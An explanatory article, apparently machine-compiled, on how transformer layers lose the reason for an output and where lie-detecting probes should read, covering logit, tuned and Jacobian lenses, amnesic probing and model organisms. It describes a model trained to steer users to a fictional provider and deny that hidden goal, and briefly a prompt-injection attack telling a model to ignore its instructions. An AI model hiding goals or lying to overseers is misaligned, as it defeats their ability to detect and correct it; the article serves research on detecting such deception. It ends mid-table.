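# Where a language model's forward pass loses the reason for its output, and where deception probes should read

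## How a language model produces a token, and what discarding a reason could mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. A chat assistant runs such a network repeatedly, adding one piece each time. Researchers can record the numbers inside the network during a run. Towards the end of the run, those numbers reflect the word the model is about to produce more than the considerations that led to it. This makes it harder to catch a model lying by inspecting its internal state, because an honest answer and a lie can consist of the same word, and a detector applied too late in the run may pick up little besides that word.

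### From text to the next token

The network first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. For each token it looks up a vector, an ordered list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, had 96). A forward pass is one run from the input tokens, through all the layers, to a probability for every possible next token. A layer's depth is its place in the stack as a percentage, from 0 for the first layer to 100 for the last.

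A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention module and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

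$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its output. The equation implies that the final vector is the token's original vector plus everything that every layer added. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information therefore stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer actively deletes it.

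Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from that position's residual stream. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, and turns these scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to sum the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the current position's stream. Models store the keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Every layer has its own keys and values, so a later token can read what an earlier position held at 40% depth, even if that position held something different by 95%.

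After the last layer the network normalizes the vector at the final position, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum, so that they become probabilities. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*,

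$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

with $W_U$ the unembedding, LN the normalization and $h_L$ the vector after the last layer. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. In the standard design only the chosen token and the key-value cache carry over. The last layer's output vector goes no further.

Some 2026 models depart from this picture. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with several parallel residual streams per position, which a matrix mixes at every layer before the layer's new output is added. The matrix has non-negative entries, and each row and column sums to one. Mixing therefore preserves the sum of the streams, but information encoded in the differences between them can fade without any layer deleting it. *Motif 3* (2026) uses four such streams. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses its key-value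 cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens, so later tokens read a blend of positions outside a small window. Findings from single-stream models may not carry over unchanged to these designs.

### Reading the vectors inside

A lens turns an intermediate vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest one takes the vector from, for example, layer 20 of 40 and feeds it directly into the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no labelled examples, and its output is easy to inspect, but it can only display single tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which may appear as the fragment "photo", leaving the reader to guess the rest.

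A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property, which the researcher chooses in advance. To build a lie probe, one collects vectors from a given layer and token position, labels each as coming from a lie or an honest answer, and fits the classifier to those labels. A linear probe has the form

$$P(\text{lie}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a direction in the vector space, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. High accuracy shows that a linear reader can extract the property from the vector. Low accuracy has two explanations, since the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak to find it. Neither result shows whether the model itself uses the property. A probe can also succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies lying in the training examples, or by sheer fitting capacity.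 To check for the latter, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and seeing how much better it does on the real ones.

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Ten lies and ten honest answers make 100 pairs; if the lie gets the higher score in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The measure works for any kind of score. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) applies it to a reward model, a model that grades answers during training, to see how often it scores an undetected deceptive answer above an honest one. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show what threshold to use for flagging an answer. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector that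 catches 90% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers will raise about 22 false alarms for every lie it catches.

### One answer, two reasons

Suppose a developer asks a model whether it has a hidden goal of steering customers to Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and the model says "No". Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Telling FIBS* using model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. One of these models steers users who ask about graphics processors towards renting from Bird Labs whenever its instructions mark them as enterprise customers, and it denies having this goal. Its "No" to such a user is a lie, though the same answer would be true from a model without that training.

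The two cases form a same-answer pair. Someone who sees only the text cannot tell them apart, so any difference must lie in the route, the internal computation by which the model reaches its output. For the model to output "No", the final vector has to score highly against the "No" row of the unembedding in both cases. The vector may or may not differ in other ways.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two often lets an observer predict the third. If we apply the triad to the lying model and add the pressures of its situation, the reason for its "No" has three parts: the facts the model holds (it does promote Bird Labs), its aim (keeping the developer from finding out), and the instruction or incentive it responds to (training that rewarded denial).

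All of these are hard to establish. For facts, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. They conclude that the prompt had changed the model's belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere. Hollinsworth and colleagues credit a model with a belief if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without it. For a hidden goal that researchers trained into a model, the case rests mainly on the last criterion.

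Instructions can produce falsehoods that resemble deception. In another case Smith and colleagues discuss, a user asks a virology question, says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues read the response as a compromise between refusing and following the format. A model's aims are even harder to identify. We can assume that an animal is hungry or afraid and infer what it believes from how it acts. Nobody has a comparable list of drives for language models, so a single answer fits many combinations of belief and aim.

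The model may also have no reason of this sort. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. That model probably just gives a learned response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, if a model organism has simply learned to say "No" to questions about hidden goals, its forward pass may never use the goal, in which case a probe that finds no trace of the goal is correct.

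Many experiments on what vectors lose with depth test only whether one can still identify the token at a given input position. This surface identity is different from the reason for the output, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about whether the reason is lost. The developer's question is word for word the same in both halves of the pair, so a vector could preserve every input token and still fail to separate the lie from the truth. It could also lose the exact wording but keep the fact that the answer is false.

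### Four senses of "discarded"

Saying that a model discards its reason can mean that the reason is erased from the vector, that a simple probe can no longer read it, that later computation does not use it, or that it is obscured by larger components. These possibilities require different experiments to test, and evidence for one may not settle whether the others are true.

A reason is **erased** from the vector if the vector no longer varies with it at all. Because layers only add to the vector, erasing a reason requires a later layer to write the negative of what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point against their input weights, and in some attention heads, which attend mainly to the current token and appear to write its content back with the sign reversed. They suspect the cause is competition for space, since halfway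 up a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Researchers test for erasure by training the strongest reader they can to recover the reason from the vector. If the reader succeeds, the reason was not erased, but failure is only weak evidence of erasure because a better reader might have succeeded. Even if a reason is erased from a late vector, the key-value cache from earlier layers is unchanged, so the model may still hold the reason there.

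**No longer readable by a simple probe.** Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's information theory the message carries full information about the enemy's plans, yet a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing. They define the information in $X$ about $Y$ relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers:

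$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

The last term is the smallest average error, measured as negative log-probability, that any reader in the family can reach when predicting $Y$ from $X$. The term before it is the smallest average error without access to $X$. If the family contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information, which no processing of $X$ can increase. With a limited family, decryption creates usable information, and a layer that scrambles a vector can destroy it without reducing the mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that two representations are equally useful to an unlimited reader whenever a one-to-one mapping connects them.

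The experiment here compares readers of different strength on the same vectors at each layer. If a linear probe's accuracy falls with depth but a nonlinear reader's does not, the reason has become harder to read. However, an expressive reader may compute the property from other content in the vector, which makes the random-label check even more necessary.

**Present but not used.** To test whether a model uses information it holds, researchers remove the information and check whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the surrounding context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered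 vector to BERT's word-prediction layer. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the model relied on the property. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them. One might expect the same of a reason once the model's answer is settled.

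*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original removal procedure is imprecise, since removing random directions did more damage in two of three cases, and that two newer procedures do better. Even with clean removal, an unchanged output does not prove that the model didn't use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. In activation patching, researchers instead copy one component of a vector from one run into another and check whether the output changes accordingly. Both tests are hard to interpret on a same-answer pair, because the next token is "No" either way, and deleting or swapping the reason may leave it unchanged whatever part the reason played earlier. Any effect would have to appear in the probability of "Yes" or in what the model writes afterwards.

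The reason can also be **swamped**, meaning that it keeps its size while a much larger component is added to the vector. In eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, Lombardo and colleagues found that roughly the last fifth of the layers makes large updates along few directions, and that these updates write the winning token into the form the unembedding reads. Suppose the vector is $10u + w$, where $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $u$ points towards "No", and $w$ stands for "this is false". The cosine similarity between the vector and $w$ is only about 0.1, and a method that ranks components by size will miss $w$, but a linear probe along $w$ still returns exactly 1.

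To test for swamping, researchers measure how much of the vector each direction accounts for, then remove the largest directions and see whether a weak readout recovers. Swamping should affect a trained probe less than a lens, because in a same-answer pair the large component points towards "No" in both cases and adds about the same amount to both scores. The constant $b$ can absorb that amount. If the component's size varies between examples, the probe needs more data to find a direction that ignores it.

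## What lens methods show about the last layers

Much of the evidence that a model's late layers represent the next token comes from lenses. The three relevant here all end by passing a vector through the model's own normalization and unembedding, and they differ only in what they do to the vector before that.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is the simple lens described earlier, and it does nothing to the vector. To see what this leaves out, let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Starting from the vector at any layer $\ell$, the model's true output is

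$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)\Big)$$

As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

The lens shows the tokens the model would favour if the later layers added nothing. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the lens returns the model's own output, whatever else the vector may contain.

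In GPT-2, the lens's distributions move fairly steadily towards the final one with depth. The lens works less well on other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" traces the logit lens's failures to two causes. First, the updates from later layers do not average out to zero, so dropping them pushes every readout in the same direction. The paper measures this bias by comparing the lens's average distribution over a large body of text with the model's average output, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs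 of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. Second, models encode the same content along different directions at different depths, often with a sharp change at the final layer, so decoding an early layer's vector as if it came from the final layer can produce nonsense.

The blog article *J-Space* (2026) gives a small demonstration of the logit lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the lens listed filler such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

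### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to translate each layer's vector into the final layer's terms before reading it. Their tuned lens applies an affine map, which means a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, with a separate pair for each layer:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

They fit the map by minimizing the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens's distribution $q_\ell$,

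$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The model stays frozen and the procedure needs no labels, only text. Training took 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps takes less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and with far less bias. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether it relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they looked for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's own forward pass. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely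 on features the model doesn't use, but it doesn't show how much of what the model uses is missing from the lens.

The tuned lens seems to leave out a good deal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on prompts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 can answer only through an unspoken intermediate step. In one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of Mars. Their own lens, described below, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards. "Mars" appeared in its list in some layers, but below predictions of the output. Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead".

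The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output distribution, so it gains nothing by displaying the intermediate step "Mars" if the vector already contains a hint that the answer will be a colour. The problem is worse in roughly the first third of the layers, where the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens comes from the learned bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. So when a tuned lens displays the output token at a middle layer, we learn that the output is predictable from that layer's vector, but almost nothing about whether the vector still contains the intermediate step.

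The sequence of distributions from the first layer to the last, which Belrose and colleagues call the prediction trajectory, can hold information that the final distribution lacks. They gave three models worked examples with wrong answers, then a new question of the same kind. On a test of how sentences relate, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

They also used the trajectory to detect prompt injection, an attack in which untrusted text tells a model to abandon its task. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They represented each run by the log-probabilities that the tuned lens gave to each answer option at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to normal runs only and tested them on detecting the attacked runs.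 Their AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 on five tasks and between 0.59 and 0.81 on the other four. Results were mostly worse with the logit lens, and on one yes-or-no task a detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

This result is encouraging for detecting how a model reached its answer, but two details weaken it. First, a simpler baseline, which measures how far the middle layer's vector lies from normal ones, scored 1.00 on six of the nine tasks and did worse than the trajectory on only one. Second, the attack usually changed the answer. In four of the five tasks with near-perfect detection, it cut the model's accuracy to 7% or less, so a detector could have learned much of what it needed from the late part of the trajectory, where the lens shows the altered answer. On the science questions of SciQ, where accuracy fell only from 96% to 63%, the AUROC was at most 0.64. The experiment doesn't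 test whether trajectories can separate the two halves of a same-answer pair.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also applies one matrix per layer, but they compute the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match the output. Suppose we nudge the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions too. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that describes this shift: each entry gives the change in one component of a final vector per unit of change in one component of the intermediate vector. The lens uses its average,

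$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

taken over source positions $t$, over target positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and over a set of prompts. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one sentence. Suppose a direction at 60% depth stands for Mars. In a prompt about the planet's colour, a nudge along that direction makes "red" more likely, and in a prompt about Roman gods it makes "war" more likely. In many contexts it also makes the model slightly more likely to output "Mars", either immediately or a few sentences later. When the effects are averaged over enough text, the "Mars" effect remains and the others shrink. The top of the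 list should therefore contain words the model could output in a suitable context, including words it is not about to output.

To fit the lens, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's training data, though ten were enough to beat the other two lenses. The fit does not reward agreement with the output, and through most of the network the J-lens predicts the output worse than even the logit lens does, which they regard as a strength. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a token's score as the dot product of the vector with a fixed direction for that token, divided by a positive number that is the same for every token. A J-lens therefore works like a set of linear probes whose weights come from the model's derivatives instead of labelled examples, with one probe for each token in the vocabulary and none for a reason that has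 no single-token name.

On the spider prompt, the J-lens shows the intermediate step earlier. In *J-Space*, "spiders" appears at layer 21 of Gemma and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the concept. They exchanged the vector's component along the "spider" direction for the one along "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

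Gurnee and colleagues then tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered more of the intermediates than the other lenses on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for an intermediate changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. They still rate the logit lens as very useful in practice because it shows much of the same content as the J-lens in the later layers.

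### Three bands of layers

With this lens, Gurnee and colleagues measured how readouts change across 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5. Four of their measures matter here:

- **Next-token match** is the share of positions at which the lens's top tokens include the one the model rates most likely to come next.
- **Excess kurtosis** is high when a few tokens score far above all the others, and about zero when the scores look like random noise.
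- **Persistence** compares how often the same token tops the list at nearby positions with how often this happens after shuffling the positions.
- **Dimensionality** is the share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens's token directions spread over.

| Measure | Below about 38% depth | About 38% to 92% | Above about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token match | Near zero for most of the band | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
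| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | Peaks | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensionality | Low | High | Rises again |

Gurnee and colleagues call the three bands sensory, workspace and motor, by analogy with a theory of how the brain makes information available for report and reasoning. The motor layers are the output-aligned layers, where the readout switches to the token the model is about to produce. Kurtosis drops there while next-token match rises steeply. Kurtosis describes the shape of the scores before the softmax, not their overall size, so a drop doesn't mean that the model's next-token prediction has become less certain.

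The most informative difference between the middle and last layers is how long a concept persists in the readout. In the middle layers, the same concept tends to stay on top from one position to the next, while in the last layers the top token changes as often as the next word does. A concept that has disappeared from the readout at 95% depth will therefore often reappear at 60% depth one position later.

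Gurnee and colleagues observed the switch at a single token. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The tokenizer splits "crookedly" into fragments, and they applied the lens at "ook", where the model has to produce "edly" next. At intermediate layers, the readout included words for the side task, such as "fruit", "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". Then "orange" ranked first over a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes near it. In the final layers, "edly" replaced both. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at "ook" went from "arithmetic" and "math" through "nine" to "seven", and then switched to the next token as before. Over many trials without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared.

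Like a same-answer pair, these runs have the same visible token, "edly", and differ clearly in the middle layers but not in the late readouts. But the model writes "edly" because it is copying a sentence, and the citrus fruit is a side task with no influence on the next token. The example shows that late readouts drop content unrelated to the coming word. The Mars prompt is closer to the case of interest, because the model needs the intermediate "Mars" to get the answer, and the readout still changes from "Mars" to "red".

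Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers, only two of which lie above the 92% boundary. They note that such sparse sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are. They also describe their choice of boundary as somewhat post hoc and offer no principled definition of an output-aligned representation. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band as well.

All four measures also depend on the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lower boundary without the lens by replacing a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varying the proportions. In early layers the model's vector followed the blend smoothly, but from about 38% depth it snapped to one country or the other. They report no comparable lens-free test for the upper boundary.

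Another of their experiments suggests that the turn towards the output starts well before 92% depth. They wrote 63 prompts that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction between 75% and 92% depth made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it between 38% and 54% had little effect when the model had to name the country described, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it had to name a different one. The early part of the middle band seems to hold the concept for whatever the task requires, while the later part already promotes the word.

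Later studies often take the band as given. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages its readouts over layers 24 to 58 of 63. This applies the same 38% to 92% range to another model, so the choice of layers does not independently confirm the range. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in open models, fixed its readout at two-thirds depth, also based on that range, but it tested the other layers too and got the best results from the middle to late ones.

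Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the lens fitting and many of the causal experiments on three open models. One was Qwen3.6-27B, which has an ordinary stack of 64 layers, and the other two were looped models, which run the same layers several times within one forward pass. In all three models, Wang and Reid found concepts that they could name with the lens and steer with interventions, although the looped models differed in where an intervention had to act.

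### What follows when a lens displays only the output

In the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5, the three lenses give nearly the same readouts. Their token directions line up, the KL divergence between their readouts drops to zero, and they nearly always agree on the top token. This agreement follows from their formulas, so it is not independent confirmation of a finding. The logit lens leaves out the remaining layers' updates, and almost none remain near the end. The tuned lens needs no correction once the vector already produces the right output. $J_\ell$ approaches the identity because, at the last layer, it is the derivative of the final vector with respect to itself. Any lens of this kind must therefore show the output token in the last layers, even if the vector contains a lot of other information.

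Part of the J-lens's switch from "orange" to "edly" also follows from what the lens measures. The lens tracks a vector's effects on what the model will write, averaged over the present position and all later ones, so it can pick up concepts the model may mention later. But a vector can influence later positions only through the attention modules still above it, and after the last of these it can influence none. The higher the layer, the more its effects narrow to the next token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared size of the derivative for every pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B. In the later layers, the pairs in which source and target are the same position stood out.

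Yan and colleagues also offer an account of what the lens estimates. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and future final vectors that follow from an intermediate vector $h$. If the vectors $h$ had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma would give

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$ and Cov denotes covariance. The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. On this view the J-lens approximates the best linear forecast of the model's future final states. Two errors disturb it, one because the real network is not linear and one because real vectors are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B both shrank as the source layer approached the output. If this is right, the lens is at its most accurate in the last layers. What it reports there so accurately is the output,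 which is no help if one wants to know the reason.

Yan and colleagues tried to build a lens that recovers intermediate concepts but not the next token. They left out the derivatives from each position to itself, which made next-token prediction worse, as intended, but also reduced the recovery of intermediate concepts by about a fifth. They had more success keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives, which raised concept recovery by 18%.

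Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the vectors inside language models are far from Gaussian, with a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a unit direction $v$, the size of the lens's response splits exactly into three factors:

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

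Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1, with $\rho_\tau$ high if the effect is similar at different later positions and $\rho_c$ high if it is similar in different contexts. In four open models, the directions the J-lens ranked highest scored well on all three factors, and more consistently than those from standard alternatives. The theory explains why citrus fruit is an easy target, since the instruction applies equally at every token of the copied sentence.

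Because a J-lens averages over contexts, it could largely miss a consideration that determines the answer, at any depth. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a rule such as "today is opposite day", which changes how the model must process everything else. A direction that means "give the opposite of the true answer" would push the model towards "No" after some questions and towards "Yes" after others, and these effects would largely cancel in the average. The direction would show up in a readout only if it also made the model more likely to say a word like "lie" or "opposite".

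Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case of this in the middle band. They built a probe for past tense and removed the part that the top 25 J-lens directions could account for. Real past-tense sentences still moved the probe by six standard deviations, yet the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. In a related test, the model's next-word predictions matched the tense of a passage even though "past" never appeared in the readout. They also estimate that the concepts the lens displays account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, so the list omits most of what a vector contains.

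In the last layers, the list is even less informative because the softmax magnifies differences between scores. Take the earlier vector $10u + w$, where $u$ points towards "No" and $w$ stands for "this is false", and suppose that the unembedding's row for "false" points along $w$. "No" then scores 10 and "false" scores 1, so the softmax makes "false" about 8,100 times less likely than "No". With a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, many unrelated words may outrank "false". A reader who checks only the top ten would then miss it, although a linear probe along $w$ would detect it.

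Far from the output, a blank readout can also mean that the lens has failed. Wang and Reid used a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", which required the model to represent Italy without reading the word. In Qwen3.6-27B, they applied the averaged Jacobian across 39 layers. The result was useless by general measures, with its top token matching the model's final output only 2% of the time, but "Italy" still appeared in the readout. In the looped model Ouro-2.6B, a lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three of the four loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop on.

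Ouro is also evidence that output-aligned vectors can hold more than the logit lens shows. Its training requires the vectors at the end of every loop to predict the next token, and the lens's readings there match the model's final choice up to 92% of the time. The next loop starts from those same vectors, and Wang and Reid found "Italy" in the middle layers of both the second and third loops. Taken over all positions, the vectors passed between those two loops must have held enough for the model to arrive at "Italy" again.

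They may have held only the clues, such as "boot" and "currency", and not the conclusion. Ouro's loop-end vectors also serve as input to the next loop. In an ordinary model, no layer follows the last one, and training does not require the final vector to hold anything beyond the next-token prediction.

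## How information about the input fades, and why training allows it

In the last layers, the next token comes to dominate a lens's readout, but this doesn't show whether other information has left the vector. To find out, researchers have measured how much information about the input each layer's vectors contain, usually about which token was at a given position.

### Input and output information by layer

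Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained three models with the same architecture, data and starting parameters but different objectives. One predicted the next word from the words before it, as chat models do. Another filled in masked words, as BERT does. The third was the encoder of a translation system, which turns a sentence into vectors for a separate decoder.

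At each layer they estimated the mutual information between the vector at a position and the token the model had read there. Exact vectors hardly ever repeat, so they sorted the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 commonest tokens into 10,000 clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster number. For a token $T$ and a cluster $C$, the mutual information is

$$I(T;C)=\sum_{t,c}p(t,c)\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

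This is zero if the cluster is no help in guessing the token, and largest if every cluster contains a single token.

In the next-word model, information about the input token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. The translation encoder lost much less information about the input token. The masked-word model lost this information at first, then recovered it in the top two layers, where it had to output that token. The models differed only in their training objective, so the objective must explain these differences. A next-word model uses its top vector only to predict the next word, whereas a translation encoder predicts nothing at its own positions and its decoder may need every word.

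Voita and colleagues warn that mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample of high-dimensional vectors. Clustering adds another difficulty because it groups vectors by distance, which depends mostly on their largest components. If the late layers add a large component for the next token, the vectors will cluster by next token and the estimate will fall, even if the input token is still readable from a smaller component. The result is therefore as consistent with larger components swamping the input information as with the model erasing it.

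A measurement in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) has the same weakness but gives a better idea of the size of the effect. For each token in a text, it gives the share of the nearest vectors that belong to other occurrences of the same word. The share stays close to 1 through the early and middle layers, but in text with a varied vocabulary it drops to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers. Even after this large drop, the share is about a thousand times larger than it would be if word identity no longer mattered at all.

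### One vector, two jobs

A trained probe can use a small direction that clustering would miss. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained linear probes at every layer of an ordinary 12-layer transformer to identify the previous token. Any information about that token in the residual stream must have arrived through attention.

Kim scored the probes by the average negative log-probability, in nats, that they gave the correct token. This loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, the last layer. A loss of $x$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-x}$ for the correct token, so that probability fell from about 12% to about 2%. Guessing the previous token from the current one alone gives a loss of 5.24, so the last layer still held some information about the previous token. The probe there kept roughly two-fifths of its layer 10 advantage over that guess.

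Part of that remainder may come from the prediction itself. After "the United States of", a probe could still predict that "States" came before "of" even if the vector encoded little more than the next word, "America".

Kim compared this model with designs that separate two jobs an ordinary transformer does with the same vector. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes these jobs as helping to predict the next token and supplying the keys and values that later positions read. The paper's model inserts an extra slot after every token and makes its prediction there. Later positions can read that slot only within a short window, but they can always read the token's own slot.

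The two slots share weights, which makes it hard to tell what each one computes. Kim therefore also built models with two separate stacks of layers, one to store context and one to predict. In the two-tower model, each prediction layer reads the storage layer at the same depth. In the sequential model, every prediction layer reads the last storage layer. The table gives the probe losses at the last layer of each stream. A lower loss means the token is easier for the probe to read.

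| Model | Previous token, storage stream | Previous token, prediction stream | Next token, prediction stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer (one stream) | 3.98 | 3.98 | 3.69 |
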